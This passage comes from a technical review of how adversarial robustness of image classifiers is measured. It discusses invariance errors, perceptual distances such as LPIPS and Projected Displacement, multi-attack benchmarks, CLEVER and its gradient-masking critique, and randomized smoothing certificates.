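Scores are higher in the last column because a larger alteration is more likely to change the model's answer too. The percentages for altered digits come from only a few dozen images, but a separate test supports them. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models with radii from 0 to 0.4, those with larger radii agreed with people less often. Even models trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

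They also examined a model certified to give the original label to at least 87% of test digits after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. Agreement was low because people had changed their answers, not because the proof was wrong.

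A model can have this fault and still do well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues show why with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the first, but only because of how the data was cleaned. A classifier that relies on the second feature keeps its prediction under any change smaller than 1, even though a change just over 0.5 can flip the true class. At a radius of 0.9, it therefore gets a much higher robust accuracy than a classifier that uses the first feature.

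In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like the second feature. Many bright pixels are a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset, and this signal survives changes of 0.4, but they are not what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the models less invariant, though those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST radii. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that some defences aim for 32/255 and may already be too invariant, because other researchers have shown that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people on these images.

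### The best CIFAR-10 score so far

On CIFAR-10, an undefended network has a robust accuracy of 0%, and the best-known early defence, from 2018, has 44%. The best robust accuracy had reached 66% by October 2020, but progress has slowed a good deal since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the network Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 was still first in the RobustBench ranking in June 2026.

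Two published figures are higher than 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust model. But RobustBench also records an attack adapted to the modification, which lowers the figure to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, a different type of network. That result was measured only with AutoAttack, though no published adaptive attack has lowered it.

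Even the vision transformer is more than 15 points below the human estimate of 90.46%, so invalid images do not yet limit the best networks. Many other networks misclassify enough unaltered images that they would stay below the estimate even if every attack on them failed. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench classify 87.5% of unaltered images correctly on average, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

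The ceiling will matter more as scores approach it. If a network ever reached 95% at 8/255, it would most likely be insensitive to some changes that people can see.

A score of 90% also would not show that a network sees as people do, because the benchmark covers only images very close to test photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy confidently assigned a narrower range of images to a class, but even the most robust did so for vast numbers of images in which people would not see that class. *A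 New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) leaves open whether robustness to small changes also helps against large changes that leave a model's answer the same.

### Three raters and small images

Three people from one research team are a small sample, but the images they classified make up only 26% of the test set, which limits how far the human estimate can move. If other people did ten points better on those images, the estimate would rise by 2.6 points. If people did as badly as GPT-4, the estimate would be 85%, and if the attack had no effect on them, it would be at most about 97%. The best networks score below this whole range. The close match between the human estimate and the scaling law's ceiling is less reliable, because either number could easily move by several points.

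The choice of raters matters more for deciding which images are invalid. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement varied widely from person to person and depended on which answers were offered. Some participants seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Bartoldson's raters also had to pick one of ten classes, so some of their shared errors may have been guesses. But the earlier experiments did not use attacks on a highly robust network, which Gaziv and colleagues found to disrupt human vision.

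An informal demonstration on a different defence is consistent with Bartoldson's study. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort argues that such cases should not automatically count as failures of the model. The audience, too, chose from a short list of answers.

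CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a few altered pixels can change an animal's head. Gaziv and colleagues disrupted people's perception of high-resolution images too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle changes to natural images influence people's judgements. Neither result establishes the share of ImageNet test images that become invalid at the usual radius of 4/255. Measuring it would require people to classify attacked ImageNet images, as Bartoldson's team did for CIFAR-10.

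## Replacing pixel distance and testing on unseen attacks

A norm ball large enough to contain a shifted or blurred photograph usually also contains photographs of other things. Some researchers therefore replace the norm with a distance that better reflects what people see or what changes the true label. Others test each model on many kinds of change, including kinds it was not trained on.

### A distance taken from a neural network

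An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns pixels into a label. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports that differences between two images' activations matched people's judgements of similarity far better than any earlier formula. This held for networks of different designs, and even for networks trained without labels. The resulting distance is called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

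Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define what an attacker may do. They compute it in four steps:

1. Feed both images through a network and record the activations of each layer. At every position in the image, a layer has a short list of activations, one for each feature it detects.
2. Rescale each of these short lists to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
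4. Join everything into one long list, φ(*x*), and take the L2 distance between the lists of the two images: *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ‖φ(*x*₁) − φ(*x*₂)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has one position and two features, with activations (3, 4) for the original image. Doubling them to (6, 8) gives a distance of zero, because both pairs rescale to (0.6, 0.8). Changing them to (4, 3) gives a distance of about 0.28, although the raw activations move much less. The distance therefore depends only on the relative sizes of the features. The original LPIPS also weights each feature to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights because the unweighted version also follows human judgement well.

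Their attacker may make any change with an LPIPS distance of at most ε. This limit is meant to approximate the set of changes people cannot see, so it excludes an obvious patch stuck over part of a picture. Finding the worst allowed change is harder than in a norm ball because the boundary has a complicated shape. Their strongest attack maximises the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct label, minus a penalty of λ × max(0, *d* − ε), where *d* is the LPIPS distance. The penalty applies only when *d* exceeds ε, and the attack adjusts λ until the result stays within the limit. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, this attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

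To test whether LPIPS tracks what people notice, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how visible various adversarial changes were. The study covered seven types of change, including norm-bounded changes, warping and recolouring, each at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with people's answers for every type.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network on LPIPS-bounded attacks and tested it on five types of attack not used in training: L-infinity, L2, warping, recolouring, and changes to an image's compressed JPEG form. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. By this standard, the network was 32.5% accurate on ImageNet-100, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity attacks.

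These results show that training on one broad set of changes can protect against several narrower ones. But the five test attacks make small changes that lie almost entirely inside the set LPIPS is meant to approximate, so although they were new to the network, they were not very different from the changes it trained on. Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 complaint also still applies, since few real attackers need their changes to be invisible.

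### Fooling the distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) object that all distances that depend on a neural network are open to attack.

Errors in the LPIPS distance can make a robustness score too high or too low. If an image looks unchanged to a person but has a large LPIPS distance from the original, the test leaves it out, and the model's score can be too high. If an image looks clearly different but has a small LPIPS distance, the test may mark the model wrong for not giving the original label, even though the picture now shows something else. Attacks make this second error more likely because they search for images that fool the classifier at a small LPIPS distance, and they can find images that also fool the network used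 to compute LPIPS.

How much this matters depends on how the distance is used. It led Mangal and colleagues, who want proofs, to stick with norms. A score based on attacks can tolerate some errors, because researchers can show the altered images to people and count how often the distance was wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues have some evidence of this sort. Among attacks equally visible to people, their LPIPS attack was by far the strongest they tried, which would be unlikely if it worked mainly by making visible changes that LPIPS missed. Their study does not cover later attacks aimed at the LPIPS network itself.

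### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the problem by using no network at all. Their measure, Projected Displacement, is based on how far a change moves an image towards known examples of other classes. It concerns the true label and not visibility, so a large and obvious change can still count as harmless. For an image *x* and a change δ, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose 50 training examples from each class, spread out so that together they represent the class.
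2. For each chosen example *x̃* from a different class than *x*, compute the direction from *x* to *x̃*, which is *u* = (*x̃* − *x*)/‖*x̃* − *x*‖₂. Muthukumar and colleagues call this an unsafe direction, because moving far enough along it changes the true label.
3. Project δ onto *u*, which gives the distance that δ moves the image in that direction. If the result is negative, the change moves the image away from *x̃*, and zero takes its place.
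4. Divide by half the distance between *x* and *x̃*.
5. Take the largest result over all the chosen examples. This is the threat of the change.

As a formula, the threat is the maximum over *x̃* of max(⟨δ, *u*⟩, 0) / (½‖*x̃* − *x*‖₂), where ⟨δ, *u*⟩ is the projection. The half in step 4 is a rule of thumb. If we divided by the full distance, the threat would reach 1 only when the perturbed input reached the other example, and the label changes somewhere before that.

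In this invented example, each image has only two numbers. The original is a cat at (0, 0), and the chosen dogs are at (4, 0) and (6, 8), which are 4 and 10 away from it. The next table gives the results of steps 3 and 4 for three changes.

| Change | Towards the dog at (4, 0) | Towards the dog at (6, 8) | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3/2 = 1.5 | 1.8/5 = 0.36 | 1.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0/2 = 0 | 2.4/5 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
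| (−3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes have length 3 in L1, L2 and L-infinity, so no ball in these norms can contain one without the others. If the threat is limited to 1, a robust model must still output "cat" after the changes (0, 3) and (−3, 0), but not after (3, 0), which moves the input right next to a dog.

If someone knew the true label of every possible image, they could divide in step 4 by the exact distance at which the label first changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change that alters the true label would then have a threat greater than 1. A model could therefore be both correct and robust up to a threat of 1 everywhere, which is impossible with large norm balls. But, as with Tramèr and colleagues' perfect distance, knowing all the true labels would already solve the classification problem, so the method uses 50 examples per class as a rough substitute for that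 knowledge.

One of their illustrations applies four changes to an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip, all with the same very large L-infinity size of 240/255. The threat is 0.38 for altered colour saturation, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another class. The order is sensible, but a threat limit of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur.

They also ran a larger comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For harmless changes, they used 30 styles of corruption, such as blur, frost and compression, at five strengths each. For label-changing ones, they took the difference between two photographs of different classes. Any L-infinity limit tight enough to keep out the label-changing differences also kept out many corruptions. A Projected Displacement limit of 1 admitted most corruptions and was well below the label-changing differences' average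 threat of about 2. DreamSim, a network-based distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, separated the two groups about as well. Some severe weather and digital corruptions scored high on both measures, which Muthukumar and colleagues consider reasonable because little of the original picture is left.

This was a fairly easy test, because replacing a whole photograph with another is a much cruder change than the 8/255 attack that made a horse look like a dog to Bartoldson's raters. The comparison also used averages, and the rose hip shows that individual images can fall on the wrong side of the limit.

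Projected Displacement has no network for an attacker to fool, but it ignores some changes to an image entirely. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each image has 50 unsafe directions for each of the other 999 classes, or 49,950 in total. An image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so at least 100,578 independent directions are at right angles to all the unsafe ones. A change along any of them has zero threat, whatever its size. An attacker who knew the chosen examples could search these directions for a change that alters what the picture shows.

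Muthukumar and colleagues scored six existing robust models under the new measure, while also capping the L-infinity size of each change at 16/255. Every model scored higher than with the L-infinity limit alone. The best rose from 25% to 32%, and XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17%, moving from last place to fifth. They built the attacks for the L-infinity ball and then pulled them back inside the new limits. As they concede, attacks adapted to the new measure often find more errors, so some of the rise may come from a weaker attack.

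The formula can also account for what matters in a particular task. One version counts only the pixels that belong to the object, which reduces the threat of a background change in one photograph from 1.4 to 0. Another reflects how serious a confusion would be, since it is worse to mistake a foxhound for a fire engine than for a wolfhound. The six models had nearly the same scores under every version.

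### Attacks that designers may not train on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) tests models on many kinds of distortion rather than looking for a single right distance. Designers must not train their models on the distortions in its benchmark, ImageNet-UA. The final version, from 2023, has 19 attacks, eight of which form the main test. Four of the eight cover the picture with snowflakes, wood-grain rings, patterned noise or coloured polygons. The others warp it, lower its resolution block by block, shift its colours in horizontal bars, or alter its JPEG-compressed form.

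Each attack is a function *A*(*x*, δ), where *x* is the image and δ is a list of settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake. The constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is still a norm ball, but it limits these settings rather than the change to the pixels. The attacker follows gradients to find the most damaging settings within the ball. In one comparison, this reduced accuracy to 7.2%, while trying 1,000 random settings per image left it at 74.1%.

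The score, called UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(*A*, ε_*A*, *f*)

Here *f* is the model and ε_*A* is a medium strength chosen separately for each attack. Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still recognise the distorted pictures. The majority vote of four raters was correct for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The colour-shifting attack was the exception, at 80.2%. Models therefore seldom lose marks on the benchmark for misclassifying pictures that people also misclassify.

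The next table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, which comes from the same data. ResNet-50 is an older, smaller network than the others.

| Model | L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity attacks | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L-infinity attacks | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
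| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 attacks | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity attacks | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Norm robustness and UA2 are correlated among adversarially trained models, but neither guarantees the other. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness in the L-infinity ball, yet its UA2 of 19.2% is nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 trained for that ball. It still fails on about four images in five, so Carlini and colleagues' claim that a model which fails in the ball will also fail elsewhere holds in a weak sense. But the L-infinity score is a poor way to rank models of different designs. Even among the ResNet-50s, training on L2 attacks gave a higher UA2 than training on L-infinity attacks, although most research uses L-infinity.

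The first-place ranking of DINOv2, a model trained on a very large image collection without adversarial examples, may overstate its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues attacked it in the L-infinity ball with stronger methods from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%. The same methods lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight UA2 attacks use the basic search, so better searches might also lower DINOv2's UA2.

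Replacing the search with random settings reverses part of the ranking. Under random versions of the eight distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 55.2% and the L2-trained one 43.2%. Under the searched versions, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.6% and the L2-trained network's was 13.9%. The random scores correlate with results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common corruptions such as blur and noise. A designer worried about bad weather and one worried about attackers would therefore choose different networks, even if both were considering the same eight distortions.

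Kaufmann and colleagues also tested Laidlaw's LPIPS training, on 100 ImageNet classes. It gave a UA2 of 26.2%, against 25.0% for the best norm-trained network. The lead in Laidlaw's own experiment was far larger, 32.5% against 12.3%, but the scores are not directly comparable because UA2 is an average, while Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Most of the UA2 attacks also make visible changes, which LPIPS training is not designed to handle. Adding a penalty for variation in a network's high-level features raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

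### Average and worst case

UA2 gives its eight attacks equal weight, although there is no evidence that real attackers would use them equally often. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reports both an average and a worst case. It tests 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types include norm-bounded changes, warping, recolouring, JPEG changes and LPIPS-bounded changes.

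Some attacks are so strong that no model withstands them well, so an accuracy of 20% may be poor against one attack and excellent against another. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack *P* by the best accuracy that any model can reach under it, which they estimate by adversarial training. They call the result, as a percentage, the competitiveness ratio, and summarise it in two ways:

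- average: 100 × mean over *P* of acc(*f*, *P*)/acc\*(*P*)
- worst case: 100 × minimum over *P* of acc(*f*, *P*)/acc\*(*P*)

Here acc\*(*P*) is the best accuracy for that attack. The two summaries can disagree about which model is better, as these invented accuracies show.

| | Recolouring | Warping | JPEG | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reachable | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Model P | 64% | 60% | 45% | 4% |
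| Model Q | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Model P's ratios are 80, 75, 75 and 10, so its average is 60 and its worst case is 10. Model Q's ratio is 50 for every attack, so its average and worst case are both 50. P therefore ranks higher on the average, but Q ranks higher on the worst case.

If the designers know how often each attack will occur, an average weighted by those frequencies predicts how the model will do in use. The average is misleading if attackers can find out which attack works. Against model P, they would use snow every time, which would succeed on 96% of images.

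An attacker who can choose a different attack for each image lowers accuracy further. Suppose a model withstands only recolouring on half of the images and only warping on the other half. Either attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but choosing the attack for each image reduces it to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues' 32.5% accounts for this because it counts only images that withstood all five attacks. Dai and colleagues' worst-case ratio does not account for attacks chosen separately for each image.

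The 16 real models did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case every one did worse than random guessing. Dai and colleagues conclude that progress on average robustness has left the worst case largely unsolved, and that some trends from research on single attacks do not hold for multiple attacks. Adding an attack to the list can move the average up or down, but it can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged. A long list with many attack strengths, such as this one, is therefore a severe test.

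Dai and colleagues also measure how sharply a model's accuracy drops when an attack is slightly stronger than the designers planned for. Their stability constant is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between an attack used in training and a similar one. If accuracy falls from 60% at an L2 radius of 0.50 to 57% at 0.51, the constant is at least 0.03/0.01 = 3. A low constant is desirable, but a model that fails equally at every attack strength also has one, so the constant is useful only when reported with accuracy.

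### When the defender does not know the right distance

Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, prove that for some tasks a single model must be very large to be robust under every reasonable distance, even though a small model is enough once the distance is known.

A simple version of their argument uses encryption. Each input consists of three messages, each containing the correct label, 0 or 1, encrypted with its own key. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. The distance measure that limits the attacker rules out changes to two of the messages but allows changes to the third.

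If the designers know the distance, they store the key to a protected message, and the model always reads the label correctly. If they have to choose a key before they know the distance, the attacker can try the three messages to find the one the model reads. Under the distance that lets the attacker alter this message, the attacker replaces it with an encryption of the wrong label. The other two messages are still correct, but the model cannot read them. A model with all three keys would be safe, because the attacker can alter only one message and the model could take a majority vote.

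The general theorem covers inputs with *n* parts, under mild cryptographic assumptions. If a model of size ℓ is enough when the distance is known, a model of size *n* × ℓ is enough for every distance in the family. But an attacker can fool any efficient model smaller than *n* × ℓ/2 under some distance chosen after training. With 100 parts, a model 49 times the size needed for a known distance can still fail. The designers could also store all the training data and train a new model once they learn the attacker's distance, but they may learn it only after the attack.

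Döttling and colleagues built this task for the proof, and photographs may well be easier. Their theorem rules out a general method that makes small models robust under any distance on any task, but it does not show that image classifiers are already near such a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues do note a similar trade-off in practice, where a network trained on several types of attack at once is generally less robust to each type than a network trained on that type alone.

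## CLEVER and the average certified radius: two scores computed without an attack

A score based on attacks depends on how strong the attacks are, so some researchers have tried to calculate robustness from the network itself. CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates how far an input can move before its label changes. The average certified radius, a common score since 2020, is the mean distance over a test set within which the label is proven not to change.

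### How CLEVER works

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. It builds on the reasoning behind Szegedy and colleagues' early certificates. Suppose a network scores its chosen label 10 points above another label, and this gap changes by at most 20 points per unit of distance anywhere in the surrounding ball. Then the other label's score cannot exceed the chosen label's within a distance of 10/20 = 0.5.

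The fastest rate of change within the ball is the local Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues had bounded this rate for the whole network at once. Weng and colleagues instead estimate it near one input:

score = min(*g*(*x*)/*L*, *R*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the lead, *R* is the radius of the ball, and *L* is the largest norm of the gradient of *g* anywhere in the ball. This is the L2 norm for an attacker limited in L2 and the L1 norm for an attacker limited in L-infinity, because the latter can change every pixel at once and the effects add up.

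Nobody can check every point in the ball, so CLEVER estimates *L* from a sample:

1. Pick 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient's length at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end point as *L*.
4. Divide the lead by *L*. To cover every wrong label, do the same for each one and take the lowest result.

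The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. By one of its theorems, if the maxima of many random samples converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family suits this case because it has a finite upper limit, and it fitted the sampled gradients well on nearly all images.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the distance that a strong attack needed to change the label. They included two defences: defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, and bounded ReLU, which caps each ReLU's output. The table gives average L2 distances.

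| Network | Distance the attack needed | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The CLEVER score is lower than the attack distance in every row, as an estimate of a lower bound should be. But on MNIST, bounded ReLU raised the CLEVER score by 16% and reduced the attack distance by 11%, so the two measures give opposite rankings. Attack distances are only upper bounds, so the averages don't show which ranking is right.

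Comparing CLEVER scores with attacks on individual images is more informative, because a true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the CLEVER score exceeded the L2 size of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. The excess was usually small, but it means the estimate of *L* was too low for those images.

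### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels before the image reaches an undefended network. Ordinary digital images already have about that many levels, so the network behaves almost as before and is just as easy to fool.

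The graph of the rounding function is a staircase. A random point almost certainly lands on a flat step, where a very small change to a pixel doesn't change the output. Every gradient CLEVER samples is therefore zero, so the network appears constant and the score rises to its maximum.

CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also gave a version that replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. This version meets CLEVER's formal conditions, but the score is still far too high, because the narrower the ramps, the less likely the sample is to include a point on one.

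The same thing can happen by accident. The output of a sigmoid unit levels off for large inputs, where the gradient can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Someone who gets a good CLEVER score therefore cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues replied that they compute gradients from the network's raw scores, before the final step that turns the scores into probabilities and can flatten the gradients. They also sample many points, which helps if the masking affects only a small region. For a layer such as the staircase, they use a technique from research on attacks. They run the image through the layer as usual but compute the gradient as if the layer left the image unchanged, which is nearly true.

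They tested this on an ImageNet network by adding a layer that either reduced the number of colour levels or applied JPEG compression. The average score against the second-ranked label was 0.142 without the extra layer, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with compression, so the masking no longer inflated the score.

This answers the staircase example for evaluators who know that the layer is there. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a tool for a network's own designers, who would know, but Goodfellow had already granted that a user who is aware of the masking can remove it. Accidental masking is still a problem, and the scores on Inception-v3 were too high even though that network had no defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients, which could at least alert evaluators to masking they didn't know about.

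### Attack-free scores in 2026

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises CLEVER for lacking a probabilistic interpretation and for being hard to apply to large modern networks. The paper's own score measures how fast a network's output probabilities change as the input moves. If *F*(*x*) is the Fisher information matrix at input *x*, a small change δ to the input shifts the probabilities by about ½ δᵀ*F*(*x*)δ, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The largest eigenvalue of *F*(*x*) is the sensitivity in the worst direction. One version of the score averages this eigenvalue over a set of inputs, so a lower score means a more robust network.

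Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the score and vulnerability to attack on several datasets, including medical images. They also derive an upper limit on the sensitivity of each of four network designs and rank the designs by these limits. DenseNet121 ranks as the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. But a network's sensitivity can be far below its limit, and they note that trained networks may not follow this order.

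The score also improves as the network becomes more confident. For a network with two labels, the eigenvalue equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *s*², where *p* is the probability of the chosen label and *s* is how fast its lead in raw score over the other label changes with distance. If the lead is 5 points and falls by 1 point per unit of distance, the label changes at a distance of 5 and the eigenvalue is 0.0066. Doubling all the network's raw scores makes the lead 10 and the rate 2. The label still changes at a distance of 5, but the eigenvalue drops to 0.00018, so the network looks about 37 times more robust. CLEVER would not change, because it divides the lead by the rate.

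Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on MNIST, 45 of them against one of three simple attacks, and measured how far an attack moved each image's activations in the last hidden layer. The networks trained against the L-infinity attack lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on, which would usually count as the best result, but their activations moved the most.

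Much of this conflict comes from comparing unequal attacks. The L-infinity attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full ε, while the sign attack changes every pixel by ε. At the same ε, the L-infinity attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points and the sign attack lowered it by 23.2. Under the strongest sign attack, the L-infinity-trained networks lost 72 points and the sign-trained networks lost 33. The activations of the L-infinity-trained networks also moved further, so accuracy and geometry gave the same ranking in this comparison. The measures that Ismalej and colleagues call attack-agnostic still require choosing an attack, because they are computed from attacked images.

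Other researchers study the path an attack takes because they expect robust networks to give smooth paths. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this with two networks trained on small pictures of clothing, one against attacks of size 0.1 and the other against size 0.2. The networks' average error rose along nearly the same curve during an attack, but their robust accuracy at size 0.2 was 8% and 68%, respectively.

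That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a radius of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. The directions of the attack steps are better evidence. On a scale where 1 means that successive steps point the same way, the first steps scored 0.76 on the less robust network and 0.20 on the more robust one, so a smooth path did not indicate robustness.

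### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses an existing network to build a new classifier whose robustness is easy to calculate, rather than measuring the robustness of the original network. To label an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label.

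Let *p*A be the probability that the original network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If *p*A is more than one half, the new classifier returns the same label for every change with an L2 length below

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A)

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A share *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With σ = 0.5 and *p*A = 0.84, the certified radius is about 0.5.

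The radius is proved for the worst network that could have produced this *p*A. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, which moves with it. The winning label's share of the cloud falls fastest if a flat boundary separates that label from the others, at right angles to the direction of movement. For a share *p*A of the cloud to lie on the winning side, the boundary has to be σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A) away from the image. When the image has moved that far, half the cloud is on each side and the label loses its majority. No other boundary makes this happen at a shorter distance, so the radius holds for every network with this *p*A. Because a network could have this flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from *p*A alone.

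The proof assumes nothing about the original network, so the network can be any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Certifying a radius of 3 required more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%, and only 12% of images were certified at that radius. For scale, an L2 change of 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each.

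The main drawback is that *p*A has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took a cautious lower estimate, so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) points out that, at that rate, the 50,000 images in the usual test set need over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Sampling also limits the radius to 3.8σ, because the lower estimate of *p*A is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

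### Why the average rewards easy images

The average certified radius is the mean of *R* over a test set, counting *R* as zero for every image the classifier gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences. Ten of them adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those based the claim on the average alone, and their certified accuracy was not better at every radius.

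The problem comes from the shape of Φ⁻¹. From here on, *p*A is the probability that the original network labels a noisy copy correctly. The next table gives the radius for σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error.

| *p*A | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

Raising *p*A from 0.5 to 0.6 corrects the label on a tenth of the noisy copies and adds 0.13 to the radius. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects fewer than one copy in a hundred but adds 0.38, which is more than 30 times as much per corrected copy. Raising *p*A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing. A designer who wants a high average therefore has reason to improve the network's predictions on images it already finds easy and neglect the hard ones.

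Sun and colleagues prove that even a classifier that always returns the same label can reach any average certified radius. If there are *K* classes and it always returns the most common one, it is right on at least 1/*K* of the images. Noise never changes its output, so *p*A is 1 on those images, and their certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

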